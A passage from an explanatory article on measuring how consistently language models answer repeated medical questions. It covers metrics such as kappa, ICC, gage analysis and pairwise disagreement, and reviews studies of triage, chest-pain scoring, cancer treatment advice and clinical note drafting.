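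The problem is worse in long replies, where one contrary line is a small part of the text. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about research grants had a similarity of 0.96 to a version with "may" changed to "may very well", and 0.98 to its negation. Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, used cosine similarity to score free-text entries that models had taken from pathology and radiology reports. Such a score can be high when comparing "Evidence of tumour" with "No evidence of tumour". Cao and *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) propose ways to make embeddings more sensitive to negation, but a tester should still try any embedding model on a few pairs of opposite instructions before relying on it.

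Alternatively, a second model can judge whether one reply *entails* the other, meaning that if the first is true, the second must be too. "Send to hospital" does not entail "do not send to hospital", so this test can catch the contradiction. *Semantic entropy* uses the test to group replies that entail each other, then measures how evenly the runs are spread across the groups.

The models that judge entailment are unreliable on long replies. In *UMAS* (2026), semantic entropy calculated on the full outputs of one model, Llama 4 Scout, scored 48.9% as a measure of uncertainty, where guessing would score 50%. *UMAS* therefore compares only the final answers. Entailment can also be too strict, since two replies that both advise the passenger to see a doctor do not entail each other if they name different suspected causes.

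The average similarity between runs can hide a rare contradiction, so the lowest similarity between any two runs is also worth reporting. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) found the mean simple and effective but noted that the minimum can also reveal divergence.

### Token-level entropy

Shyr and colleagues also measured how uncertain the model was as it chose each token. At position i of run r, they kept the k most probable tokens, rescaled their probabilities to add up to one, and calculated the entropy:

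Hᵣ,ᵢ = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v), summed over those k tokens

The entropy is 0 when one token is certain, and it reaches its maximum of log₂ k when all k tokens are equally likely. The study averages it over the positions in each response and then over the runs, which gives H̄, and defines

internal repeatability = 1 − H̄ / log₂ k

This score averages the uncertainty across the tokens within each run and, despite its name, does not compare runs. It gives the token that settles the decision the same weight as any other. Suppose a reply has 150 tokens, of which 149 are certain and one is an even choice between "today" and "home". The average entropy is 1/150 of a bit. With k at 30, log₂ k is 4.91, so the score is 0.999, although the model tells half the patients to stay at home. A second model that always sends the patient to a doctor, but has two equally likely synonyms at 50 of the 150 positions,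 scores only 0.93.

At temperature zero, the entropy is zero and the score is perfect, even though rounding errors can still change the reply. A tester who sees only the text can't calculate the score.

Shyr and colleagues measured reproducibility by averaging the embeddings of the 100 runs under each of five prompts and comparing the five averages. The internal version of this measure compares the prompts' average entropies, so two prompts that led to opposite advice with equal confidence would get a perfect score.

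### What Shyr and colleagues found

Repeatability depended on the combination of model, prompt and type of case. ChatGPT-4's answers were most similar in meaning when the prompt told it to estimate the probability of a diagnosis and update it with each new finding. Llama 3.2-1B, by far the smallest model, had the highest semantic reproducibility on both sets of cases, so a high score does not indicate medical ability.

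Scores differed less between prompts on the rare-disease cases than on the exam questions. Shyr and colleagues suggest that complex, detailed cases leave the model less room to vary. Another possibility is that replies to a long case repeat many of the same details, which would make them more similar even if their conclusions differed.

Repeatability was generally not linked to diagnostic accuracy, but one of the five prompts was an exception. Under the "intuitive" prompt, which told the model to use associations between symptoms, signs and laboratory results, the cases that ChatGPT-4 diagnosed correctly had higher internal repeatability (p < 0.001).

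The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the size of the study suggests, because the comparison covered only ChatGPT-4's answers to the exam questions. The accuracy judgments came from an earlier study in which physicians reviewed that model's answers, not from a review of the 100 new runs. Neither score reliably reflects a changed diagnosis, so neither is well suited to showing whether changes in diagnosis are associated with errors.

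Stability measures closer to the decision tend to rise and fall with accuracy. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 8,000 runs of four models on multi-step tasks. On tasks where a model's runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, 82% to 87% of its answers were correct, compared with 41% to 65% where they followed four or more. Difficulty explains part of this gap, because hard tasks produce both errors and disagreement. Among easy tasks, the gap ranged from 16.5 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

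### The action taken

For the patient, the most important comparison is whether the runs lead to the same action. For an agent that writes to a patient record, Bellibatlu and colleagues compare the set of orders each run placed, including their content and destination, and treat a run that placed none as an empty set. They leave out tasks on which no run placed an order, since an agent that never acts would otherwise look perfectly stable. For written advice, someone first has to sort the replies into actions, such as going to hospital, seeing a doctor that day or staying at home.

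Measuring agreement on the action doesn't capture what the patient reads about the likely cause or show whether the action was right. It can also overstate variation when two codes mean the same order.

A tester should compare the answers from repeated runs, not just their scores. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol five times on clinical questions whose answers could contain several items. Depending on the test, two runs got the same score on 80% to 92% of questions. But if the correct answer is items A and B, a run that gives only A gets the same score as a run that gives only B, so the paper also reports how often all five runs gave exactly the same complete answer.

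### Kappa and intraclass correlation

Some agreement happens by chance. If a model calls 95% of all cases urgent, two unrelated sets of its answers will match on about 90% of cases. *Kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage*, Franc, Hertelendy and colleagues (2024) had two specialists sort 391 simulated casualties into four groups. The specialists agreed on 88.2% of the casualties, but kappa was 0.81, which implies that they would have agreed on about 38% by chance.

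Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two sets of ratings, and Fleiss' kappa measures it among more than two, so testers can treat ten runs as ten raters. In *ALLMTS*, Fleiss' kappa between runs was at least 0.84 for all four triage methods. But for the language model without aids, Cohen's kappa against the reference levels was only 0.54. That model gave a wrong urgency level on all ten runs for 12 of the 50 scenarios.

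Kappa depends heavily on the mix of cases. If two runs agree on 93% of cases and the model uses two categories equally often, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.86. If one category takes 95% of the cases, kappa falls to about 0.26. Patients have the same 7% chance of getting a different answer in both situations, so a report should also give the raw agreement. Ordinary kappa also counts a difference of one urgency level as heavily as a difference of three, while weighted versions penalise larger differences more.

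For numerical scores, researchers often use the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC), the share of all variation that comes from differences between cases:

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

In this formula, σ_b² is the variance between cases and σ_w² is the variance between runs of the same case. Of the two imaginary models that score 45 out of 50, the one that always fails the same five cases has an ICC of 1, and the one that is right 90% of the time on every case has an ICC of 0. But a model that was right 99% of the time on every case would also have an ICC of 0, because its accuracy wouldn't vary between cases.

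Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran two OpenAI models with web search 64 times on each of a set of hard research tasks. GPT-4o succeeded on 6.6% of runs, with an ICC of 0.30, and GPT-5 succeeded on 44.2%, with an ICC of 0.63. The researchers conclude that GPT-5 is more consistent, but the same figures imply that two runs of GPT-5 on one task differed in success about 18% of the time, compared with about 9% for GPT-4o, which nearly always failed. ICC measures how well a run distinguishes hard tasks from easy ones. A user who wants to know how often the answer changes needs the variance between runs on the same task. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend reporting both ICC and this variance.

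ICC also has different versions, which can describe the stability of a single answer or of the average of several answers. In *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, the median ICC across models was 0.93 for a single answer and 0.99 for the average of the repeated answers. *Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device LLMs for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) uses a version that describes the average of three runs. That version suits a system that averages three runs, but it overstates the stability of the single reply a patient normally reads.

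The grader can be unstable too. Buskila had an AI grader score the same responses five times. Its intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was 0.94 on questions about diseases but 0.69 on questions about medicines, so nearly a third of the variation in the medicine scores came from the grader scoring the same text differently.

### Gage analysis

Gage repeatability and reproducibility analysis comes from factory quality control, where several inspectors measure the same parts several times with the same instrument. Franc and colleagues applied it to ChatGPT, with simulated patients as the parts and nine prompts as the inspectors. They ran every combination of patient and prompt ten times, which produced 35,190 triage decisions. They numbered the four triage groups 1 to 4.

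For each combination, they took the range of the ten results, meaning the highest number minus the lowest. If all ten runs chose the same group, the range was 0. The average of these ranges gives the variation due to repeated runs. Comparing results for the same patient across prompts gives the variation due to prompts, and what remains comes from real differences between patients:

total variance = variance between cases + variance between runs + variance between prompts

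In this study the shares were about 81%, 14% and 4%.

The analysis separates repeatability from reproducibility and can be done without knowing the correct answers. However, each source's share of the variance depends on the choice of patients. If the testers added many obviously minor and obviously critical cases, the variance between cases would grow and the share due to runs would shrink, even though the model had not changed. The range also doesn't reflect how often an unusual result occurs. Nine runs in group 1 and one in group 3 give the same range as five in each. Some gage reports use standard deviation, the square root of variance, instead. A source that accounts for 18% of the variance accounts for 42% of the total standard deviation, so anyone setting an acceptance limit has to state which scale it uses.

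### How the number of runs changes the result

Many studies count a case as unstable if its answer differed at least once. That figure rises with the number of runs. Suppose a model tells the passenger to see a doctor in 90% of runs and to rest in 10%. The case looks stable only if all k runs give the first answer or all k give the second, so the chance that it counts as unstable is 1 − 0.9ᵏ − 0.1ᵏ. Pairwise disagreement, the share of pairs of runs that differ, is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% on average for any number of runs:

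| Runs per case | Case counts as unstable | Average pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 18% |
| 3 | 27% | 18% |
| 5 | 41% | 18% |
| 10 | 65% | 18% |

A study with ten runs would therefore report more than twice as much instability as a study with three, even if both tested the same model on cases like this one. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend pairwise disagreement for this reason. More runs still make the estimate more precise and make the tester more likely to see the minority answer at all, since it fails to appear in 35% of ten-run tests.

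The measure *pass^k*, the chance that all k runs of a task succeed, depends on the number of runs by design. The model that always fails the same five of 50 cases scores 90% for any k. The model that is right nine times in ten on every case scores 90% with one run, 59% with five and 35% with ten. Pass^k is therefore a good test for a system that has to work every time. However, it counts only successes, so a model that gives five different wrong answers scores zero, as does one that gives the same wrong answer five times.

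Testers with a limited budget must choose between more cases and more runs per case. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that if cases vary five times as much as runs do, testing 100 cases with four runs each gives an average accuracy with a 68% smaller standard error than testing ten cases with 40 runs each. But four runs would miss an answer the model gives 10% of the time in about two-thirds of tests. In Mustahsan and colleagues' experiments, the ICC stabilized after 8 to 16 runs on structured tasks and needed at least 32 on complex reasoning.

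### What a report of stability should state

A stability figure applies only to the set-up that was tested, so a report should give the full prompt, the temperature and other settings, and the exact model version. The version alone may not identify the system. *A review for navigating the trade-offs* notes that some providers attach a "system fingerprint" to each response, but responses with the same fingerprint can still differ. It recommends fixing the version where possible and recording the time of each run.

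Test dates matter especially for hosted models, because a provider can change the service without changing its name. *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia*, a study of advice about a bleeding disorder in children, asked each question only once. It recommends that later studies repeat high-risk questions at least three to five times per model, on different dates and after major updates. Three to five runs are enough to reveal frequent changes, but even five will usually miss a dangerous answer that appears in one run in 100.

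The report should also state the number of cases, the number of runs per case, what counted as a different answer, and who or what made that judgement. If it gives an average across cases, it should also describe the spread. An average pairwise disagreement of 18% could mean that every case has a 10% minority answer, or that 36% of cases split evenly between two answers and the rest never change. In the second situation, the developer can focus on the cases that split.

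An adequate summary for a hypothetical triage assistant might read: "We ran the 3 March version at temperature 1, ten times on each of 200 cases, between 10 and 12 March. Two nurses sorted the replies into three urgency levels. Pairwise disagreement between runs averaged 6%. It was zero for 170 cases and above 40% for 18." A clinician would want to read those 18 cases before anyone used the assistant.

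## Triage and medical advice: what repeated runs show

Each triage category leads to different care, so a change of category between runs changes the decision. Franc and colleagues ran a large early test of whether a model puts the same patient in the same category every time. They used GPT-4 in September 2023. The model is long out of date, but they published enough detail to show how much its answers varied.

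### Disaster casualties, sorted ten times

When a disaster injures more people than rescuers can treat at once, many services sort the casualties by colour under a protocol called START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment). Red means a casualty needs treatment immediately, yellow means they can wait, green means they can walk, and black means they are dead or expected to die. Franc and colleagues had the model sort 391 simulated casualties ten times under each of nine prompts. They left the temperature at its default and told the model to answer with only a colour.

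Their gage analysis put 14% of the variance down to repeated runs and about 4% to prompts. It is easy to misread the 14% as the share of runs that changed, but the runs disagreed far more often than that. This table shows the gap between the highest and lowest of the ten results for each combination of patient and prompt, with red as 1 and black as 4:

| Gap across ten runs | Share of combinations | Example |
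|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.3% | every run says red |
| 1 | 41.5% | some runs say red, others yellow |
| 2 | 6.4% | at least one says red and one green |
| 3 | 2.8% | at least one says red and one black |

In slightly more than half of the combinations, a user who asked the question ten times would have seen at least two colours. Runs still accounted for only 14% of the variance because most of these changes were small compared with the differences between patients. The average gap was 0.63 of a group, while the patients ranged over all four groups.

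In each of the 99 combinations in the last row, at least one run gave the casualty top priority and at least one classed the same casualty as beyond help, given the same prompt. The second row is harder to interpret because the published gaps don't distinguish a change from red to yellow, which delays treatment that should start immediately, from a change from yellow to green, which matters less.

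The 4% of variance attributed to prompts also understates their effect. The model's answers matched the specialists' colour between 46.7% and 72.0% of the time, depending on the prompt. A prompt that moves a quarter of the patients by one group changes the care of all those patients, but it adds little to the total variance because most of that comes from differences between patients. Only 27 of the 391 patients got the same colour on every run of every prompt.

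Across all prompts, 63.9% of the answers matched the specialists, 32.9% were too urgent and 3.1% were not urgent enough. Franc and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis in which people using START were right 73% of the time, with 14% of their decisions too urgent and 10% not urgent enough. The model's 3.1% understates the error for red patients, because it is an average over a set with only 35 of them. For those 35, 19.1% of the answers put the patient in a less urgent group. For the 130 yellow patients, 45% of the answers were red. With this mix of casualties, a typical set of answers would put almost 60 yellow patients in the red group with about 28 who belonged there, and rescuers would have to find the critical ones among them.

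Franc and colleagues point out that repeated runs can reveal errors even when nobody knows the right answer. If a model gives the same patient two different triage colours on different runs, at least one of them is wrong. When ten runs split seven to three, at most seven can be correct, so the error rate for that patient is at least 30%.

The same group had already tested ChatGPT on 61 written emergency department cases, using the five-level Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale. They ran each case 30 times with each of six prompts, for 10,980 decisions. Repeated runs accounted for 21.0% of the variation and prompts for 4.0%. The model assigned the right level 47.5% of the time, too low a level 13.7% of the time and too high a level 38.7% of the time. More detailed prompts made its answers more reproducible but hardly more accurate.

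The two studies used different scales and different patients, and both affect the percentages, so the drop from 21% to 14% doesn't show that the model had become steadier. Franc and colleagues may also have misquoted the emergency department results in the disaster paper. They give 14%, 4.1% and 61.4%, which don't match the figures in the earlier study's abstract and are suspiciously close to the disaster study's results.

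### Five formulas for chest pain

Most chest pain has a harmless cause, but some patients are having a heart attack, so emergency doctors use points systems to estimate the risk. The TIMI score gives one point for each of seven findings, such as an age of 65 or over. The HEART score gives zero to two points for each of five. *ChatGPT provides inconsistent risk-stratification of patients with atraumatic chest pain* (2024) compared GPT-4 with both. Heston and Lewis generated 10,000 simulated patients for each score, uploaded the data to ChatGPT in five separate sessions, and asked it to rate every patient's risk and state how much weight it gave each finding.

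GPT-4's rating differed from the TIMI score in 45% of cases and from the HEART score in 48%. These percentages measure disagreement between the model and an established score, though they are sometimes mistaken for disagreement between runs. A model that used the same formula of its own every time would also have differed from TIMI, even with no variation between runs.

In each session ChatGPT wrote a single scoring formula and applied it to all 10,000 patients, so the weights in the formulas show the variability more directly. TIMI gives one point for aspirin use in the past week. Three of ChatGPT's formulas gave 0.35 points, one gave 0.70, and one subtracted 0.35, so in that session taking aspirin lowered a patient's estimated risk. The weight for a blood test that indicates heart damage ranged from 0.70 to 1.40. Despite the number of patients, the study has only five independent formulas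 for each score, which is a small sample of what the model might have written.

This kind of variability is simpler to remedy than variability in free-text advice. A hospital could save one formula, have cardiologists check it, and run it as an ordinary program that gives the same score for the same findings every time. The weights would still need to be tested against real outcomes, as the TIMI and HEART weights were.

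Heston and Lewis also created a third set of 10,000 patients, each described by 44 facts from the history and physical examination, with no test results. This time they compared the sessions with each other, sorting the model's diagnoses into five categories: cardiovascular, pulmonary, gastrointestinal, musculoskeletal and unknown. All five sessions agreed on the category for only 5% of patients, at least four agreed for 22%, and at least three for 56%. At least two agreed for more than 99% of patients, but if each session had picked a category at random, at least two would still have matched about 96% of the time.

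A change in diagnostic category could easily change a patient's care. When ChatGPT gave a cardiovascular diagnosis, it always recommended an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, as the first test. When it suspected acid reflux, it commonly recommended endoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera down the throat. A patient with a heart attack could get the wrong first test depending on which session the doctor opened. Heston and Lewis don't report the share of patients whose first test changed between sessions, so the size of this risk is unknown.

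One figure in the study is close to a real decision. Doctors use a low HEART score to identify patients who may be able to go home, and 24% of the patients ChatGPT rated as low-risk had a moderate or high HEART score. This figure again compares ChatGPT with HEART. The study doesn't show how many patients ChatGPT rated as low-risk in one session and high-risk in another.

### Changes that cross the emergency line

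For someone at home with new symptoms, the most important difference is between "go to emergency care" and any advice to wait. Ordinary agreement scores give this difference no extra weight. Suppose a tester runs two cases ten times each. In the first case, six runs recommend rest and four recommend asking a pharmacist. In the second, nine runs recommend an ambulance and one recommends rest. Pairwise disagreement is 53% in the first case and 20% in the second, so the second looks much steadier, even though it is the only one in which the runs disagree about whether to seek emergency care.

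A tester can avoid this mistake by deciding before the test which answers count as emergency care, then counting crossings of that line separately. Harada (2026), in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, did so with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Harada combined invented people with symptom descriptions in Japanese and had the model choose one of ten actions, from rest and watchful waiting to calling an ambulance. Before the test, Harada set a range of acceptable actions for each combination. One set of 24 combinations described warning signs, such as a sudden severe headache, swollen lips with throat discomfort, or bleeding that would not stop. For nearly all of these, only an emergency department or an ambulance was acceptable.

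Harada ran the model at temperature 1 and at temperature zero ("near-deterministic" in the audit) and measured how often the runs chose the most common action for each combination. For the warning signs, the lower temperature raised this share from 44% to 91% with one prompt and from 46% to 93% with the other, but it did not make the answers safer. At temperature zero, every answer was less urgent than the acceptable minimum, and the most common action for all three warning signs above was self-care. At temperature 1, every answer to the first prompt and 99.7% of answers to the second were below the minimum.

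At temperature 1, GPT-4o mini changed its recommended action very often, but it almost never switched between emergency and non-emergency care. It moved between low-urgency actions such as self-care and medicine from a pharmacy. A measure that counted only switches to or from emergency care would have rated the model almost perfectly repeatable at either temperature, even though its answers were almost always wrong.

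The audit also included 48 combinations with mild or moderate symptoms, and the model never recommended overly urgent care for them. Any recommendation short of an emergency department was acceptable for these patients, so a program that always printed "rest at home" would have got the same result, but it would also have failed on every warning sign. Harada describes the model as conservative in low-risk cases, but this result and the model's failures on warning signs are better understood as a single finding, that this model, with these prompts, hardly ever chose emergency care.

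The model also had to state how soon the person should act. For many warning signs it chose "immediately" while recommending something like self-care, which could easily mislead a tester. Harada argues that people will follow the recommended action, so a test should score it separately from the urgent-sounding words around it. Forcing the answer into a fixed format generally made runs at temperature 1 agree more often, but all the answers to warning signs still recommended too low a level of care.

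The result is harder to apply to a real chatbot because the prompts told the model to behave like a layperson with a certain income, level of anxiety and trust in doctors, and to avoid medical advice. A choice of self-care might therefore be a guess at what such a person would do rather than the advice the model would give someone who asked for help.

A second study by the same author suggests that playing a layperson does not fully explain GPT-4o mini's failure to choose emergency care. In *Simulating Lay Health-Seeking Behavior with LLM Personas and Illness Vignettes* (Harada, 2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played similar laypeople and chose from nearly the same list of actions. With both prompts, it most often chose the emergency department for the sudden headache and for the swollen lips. GPT-4o mini's failure therefore probably had more to do with the model itself or with how it responded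 to the instructions.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was not very consistent. Over three runs, the most common action made up 62% of the answers on average, where the minimum possible is 33%. Harada also compared two prompts that described the same person, one as a short story and the other as a list of traits. The chosen action differed for 10 of 24 combinations with warning signs, but for only 2 of 24 with mild symptoms. At least one of the ten differences was between two forms of emergency care. For severe breathlessness with chest pain, one prompt mostly led to the emergency department and the other to an ambulance. Harada doesn't report how many of the ten were between emergency care and something less urgent.

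Some of these differences may come from run-to-run variation rather than from the prompts. On another set of 24 combinations, Harada made the same comparison three times and found that the two prompts led to different actions for 0%, 8% and 46% of them. A researcher who had made the comparison once could have reported any of these figures.

In Harada's first experiment, the two prompts produced the same action on all 40 combinations. But the model answered both prompts in one shared context, so it had access to its first answer when it wrote the second and may have copied it. Typing "try again" into the same conversation to test repeatability creates the same problem, so each run needs a fresh session, as in the chest-pain study.

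### What is known about newer models

Neither GPT-4o mini nor Gemini 2.5 Flash is close to the best models of late 2026. Repeatability in triage may have improved since 2023. In *ALLMTS*, even the least consistent method gave the same urgency level on all ten runs for 37 of 50 scenarios (74%), compared with 49.3% of combinations in the disaster study. But the two studies used different patients, scales and prompts, and one set of cases may have been easier. Measuring the change properly would require running the 391 disaster casualties through a current model with the original nine prompts.

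The half of Harada's audit run at temperature zero is harder to repeat on the newest hosted models, because many of their providers no longer let users set the temperature. For patients who use those models, the relevant figure is how often the advice switches between emergency and non-emergency care across repeated runs at the provider's own settings.

Recent accuracy studies suggest that language models still have difficulty with warning signs. *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage* (2026), a study of outpatients with low back pain, found that both models had limited sensitivity for the serious diseases that can cause such pain, and advised against using either as an independent triage tool. *Large language models for late-life depression* (2026) scored 90 answers from each of three chatbots. The advice was not urgent enough in 10.0% of ChatGPT's answers,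 15.6% of Gemini's and 22.2% of Doubao's. Severe under-triage, which the study counted separately, occurred in 2.2%, 4.4% and 7.8% of their answers, respectively.

These percentages don't show whether a chatbot that missed a warning sign would have caught it on a second run. Running each case several times and counting severe errors separately would show how often the advice changes and how dangerous the changes are.

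Many triage studies can't be reanalysed in this way because they published only an overall score. Without the individual answers, nobody can tell which errors or changes crossed the line between emergency and non-emergency advice. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) lists the measures that earlier self-triage studies used. Several report accuracy alone, and only some report under-triage or reduce the advice to a two-way decision.

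### Cancer treatment advice

In many hospitals, a tumour board of surgeons, radiologists and other specialists meets to agree on a plan for each cancer patient, and treatment rarely depends on a single emergency decision. When a language model is asked for such a plan more than once, its answers can differ in which treatments they include, in the order of treatments, or only in how they word the explanation.

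In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of ChatGPT Responses to Breast Cancer Tumor Board Patients*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT-4.0 the cases of 362 real patients whom a panel of breast cancer experts had discussed. Three users each entered every case once. The three responses were entirely consistent for 32% of patients and had "variable content and formatting" for the other 68%. 46% of what ChatGPT wrote agreed fully with the experts.

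The 68% combines differences in content with differences in layout, and a response that only left out a detail could count as inconsistent, so the figure is not the share of patients whose treatment changed. Liao and colleagues note that ChatGPT's answers were often incomplete but not necessarily incorrect. In the abstract, they also report that 39% of responses were similar to one another, without explaining how this figure relates to the 32%. Because a different person entered the case each time, differences between the users' accounts may have added to the variation.

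Some of the changes clearly affected treatment advice. OncoDaily (2025), an oncology news site, reproduces two examples. The first patient was 43 and had breast cancer that had spread to the bones. Only one of the three responses recommended a CDK4/6 inhibitor, a drug that slows the growth of this type of cancer, and only one recommended medicine to protect the bones. The second patient was 59 and had a two-millimetre tumour. Two of the three responses suggested considering radiotherapy after her mastectomy, but none of the experts recommended radiotherapy. Two doctors who each asked once about the same patient could have received quite different advice.

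Li, Kalisa and colleagues (2025), in *The imitation game*, compared the treatment plans themselves, which makes their results easier to interpret. They took five difficult cases of soft tissue sarcoma, a rare group of cancers, for which 21 specialist centres in Germany and Austria had already proposed treatments. They then asked four models about each case 21 times, with a new conversation each time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, recommended the same plan on all 21 runs of every case. Llama 3.2-vision did so on four of the five. OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which both write out long chains of reasoning, varied much more:

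| Case | Centres choosing the most common plan | Centres choosing Claude's plan | o1 runs with its most common plan | DeepSeek-R1 runs with its most common plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 21 | 0 of 21 | 8 of 21 | 10 of 21 |
| 2 | 13 of 21 | 13 of 21 | 9 of 21 | 6 of 21 |
| 3 | 7 of 21 | 7 of 21 | 14 of 21 | 9 of 21 |
| 4 | 11 of 21 | 11 of 21 | 21 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| 5 | 2 of 21 | 1 of 21 | 10 of 21 | 19 of 21 |

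Claude was perfectly consistent even where specialists disagreed with it. In the first case, it recommended radiotherapy followed by surgery all 21 times, a plan that none of the 21 centres had chosen. The centres also disagreed widely with each other, so the plan was unusual but not certainly wrong. The backup plans included clearer errors. In case 4, the patient had worsening digestive problems, yet Claude gave observation without treatment as the best alternative to surgery on 20 of 21 runs. Li and colleagues call this answer clearly inaccurate. In case 5, DeepSeek-R1 offered amputation as its alternative on 18 of 21 runs, although the German guideline requires doctors to explore every way of saving the limb first.

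The comparison between models is not entirely fair. Li and colleagues set the temperature to zero for Claude, Llama and DeepSeek-R1, but they used o1 through its website, where they could not change the setting. DeepSeek-R1 also needed a separate program to extract information from the scans. Even so, the variation in DeepSeek-R1's output at temperature zero fits the earlier finding that long chains of reasoning give runs more chances to diverge.

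The results also depend on how finely the researchers divided the treatments. In case 1, DeepSeek-R1 gave its most common plan in 10 of 21 runs. When Li and colleagues counted radiotherapy before surgery and radiotherapy after surgery as the same treatment, that number rose to 16. Many of the changes were therefore in the timing of radiotherapy rather than in which treatments the patient would get. Timing can still matter to a patient, but a specialist would probably notice a change in timing more easily than a missing drug.

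### A figure with the wrong source

In *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a review of 31 studies, Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues (2026) make one of these results seem more general than it is. They contrast ChatGPT's 32% consistency in breast cancer with 100% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in head and neck cancer, and take the difference as a sign that stability "varies substantially across model architectures".

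The review cites Schmidl, Hütten and colleagues (2024), *Assessing the use of the novel tool Claude 3*, for the 100% figure. That study tested an earlier model, Claude 3 Opus, and ChatGPT 4.0 on 50 patients with head and neck cancer. The article reports no repeated identical runs and no consistency figure. The 100% matches Li and colleagues' result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it almost certainly comes from their five sarcoma cases.

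The contrast between 32% and 100% is very weak evidence of how the two models differ. The 32% figure comes from 362 patients and treats a difference anywhere in the response as an inconsistency. The 100% figure comes from five patients, with the temperature at zero, and considers only differences in the treatment plan. If Liao and colleagues had compared treatment plans alone, ChatGPT's figure would probably have been well above 32%.

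Schmidl and colleagues found that the wording of the question mattered. They tried eight prompts for treatment advice and used the one that scored best. In *Author's response to letter to editor* (Schmidl, Hütten and colleagues, 2026), they write that relatively small changes in how a case is presented can alter the recommendation, and they name limited reproducibility as one reason to keep such models in a supporting role. This evidence is about prompts and does not show how often an identical question gets a different answer.

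Such confusion is more likely because few researchers ask a model the same question more than once. According to Konzmann and colleagues, only 9 of the 31 studies tested whether a model gave consistent responses to the same query, and only 3 fully reported settings such as the temperature. Four systematically separated minor disagreements from clinically significant ones. In the other 27, a slightly different dose and the wrong type of treatment could both count as a disagreement, so we can't tell from their results how often a patient would have received materially different care.

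### From written cases to real patients

All the triage studies with repeated runs described here used invented patients, so researchers could ask about the same person as often as they liked without harming anyone. But the rates of disagreement they measured apply only to the cases they tested, and may be very different among people who actually use a chatbot.

In the chest-pain study, GPT-4's ratings varied most for patients in the middle of the risk scale. Their standard deviation was 0.80 points at a HEART score of 5, compared with 0.41 at a score of 1. Because Heston and Lewis generated the findings at random, most of their patients had middling scores, and only about a fifth were low-risk. Real emergency departments see many more patients whose chest pain has a harmless cause. The model might agree with HEART more often there, but even if the overall rate of disagreement were low, its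 ratings could still change often for the few patients who are hard to judge.

A written case also supplies the important facts in advance. The passenger with the sore calf mentioned a twelve-hour flight in the first message, but a real passenger may not think to mention it. The model might ask about recent travel on one run and about exercise on another, and only the first question would bring up the flight. In a real conversation, runs can therefore differ in what the model learns about the patient as well as in what it concludes. Harada's audit used single requests with no follow-up questions, so it could not capture differences in what the model learns.

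The standard for a correct answer is uncertain too. In the disaster study, a third specialist settled the cases that the first two disagreed on. Harada based the acceptable actions on published Japanese guidance, but no panel of clinicians reviewed them case by case. This uncertainty matters more for deciding which of two conflicting answers was dangerous than for measuring whether runs agree.

Finally, none of these studies recorded what patients did with the advice. A person told to rest at home might go to hospital anyway because a relative is worried, and a person told to seek emergency care might wait until morning. The breast cancer cases came from real patients, but the researchers compared ChatGPT's answers with an expert panel's and did not follow what happened to anyone who used them. A hospital could rerun stored messages from real patients, without showing anyone the answers,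 and count how often the model switches between emergency and non-emergency advice. To learn how often such a switch leads to harm, researchers would also have to record which answer each patient saw, what the patient did next, and what the illness turned out to be.

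## Notes, summaries and orders in the patient record

Language models now draft many clinical notes, and some systems can also place orders for tests and medicines. A note stays in the patient's record, where other doctors and other software may rely on it years later, whereas a patient may read a chatbot's advice only once.

### A fact that comes and goes

Suppose the passenger with the sore calf sees a doctor, and a model writes the note from a transcript of the consultation. One run produces "Left calf sore and slightly swollen since last night, three days after a twelve-hour flight. Walks normally." Another produces "One-day history of mild pain and swelling in the left calf. No difficulty walking." The different wording is harmless, since doctors also phrase their notes in many ways, but the second note leaves out the flight. If the patient comes back a week later short of breath, a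 doctor who relies on that note won't know about one of the main reasons to suspect a clot.

Everything in the second note is true, so nothing in it would make a reader suspicious. The doctor who held the consultation might remember the flight and add it, but a doctor who only has the note can't. Omissions can also spread, because clinicians copy old notes into new ones. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2010 study that put duplication across successive hospital notes at 54% to 78%.

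A useful test is to list the facts that a good note should contain and check each run for each fact. Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024) did this in *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*. They recorded 14 consultations with actors trained to play patients, had the recordings professionally transcribed, and gave each transcript to ChatGPT-4 three times. On average, 53% of the facts were correct in all three notes, and nearly 30% were correct in only one or two. The share correct in all three ranged from 22% to 79% between cases and tended to be lower for longer transcripts.

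Omissions made up 86% of the errors in ChatGPT-4's notes. In a pneumonia case, for example, the model left out the doctor's recommendation to admit the patient to hospital. The errors also differed between notes on the same case, so a clinician could not learn where to look for them.

These figures are hard to interpret because Kernberg and colleagues made all three requests for a case in one conversation, so the three notes were not independent. One of Harada's experiments had the same flaw. The model Kernberg tested is also long out of date. Comparing the notes fact by fact is still the right method, though later studies have often used weaker ones.

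### Twelve models at temperature zero

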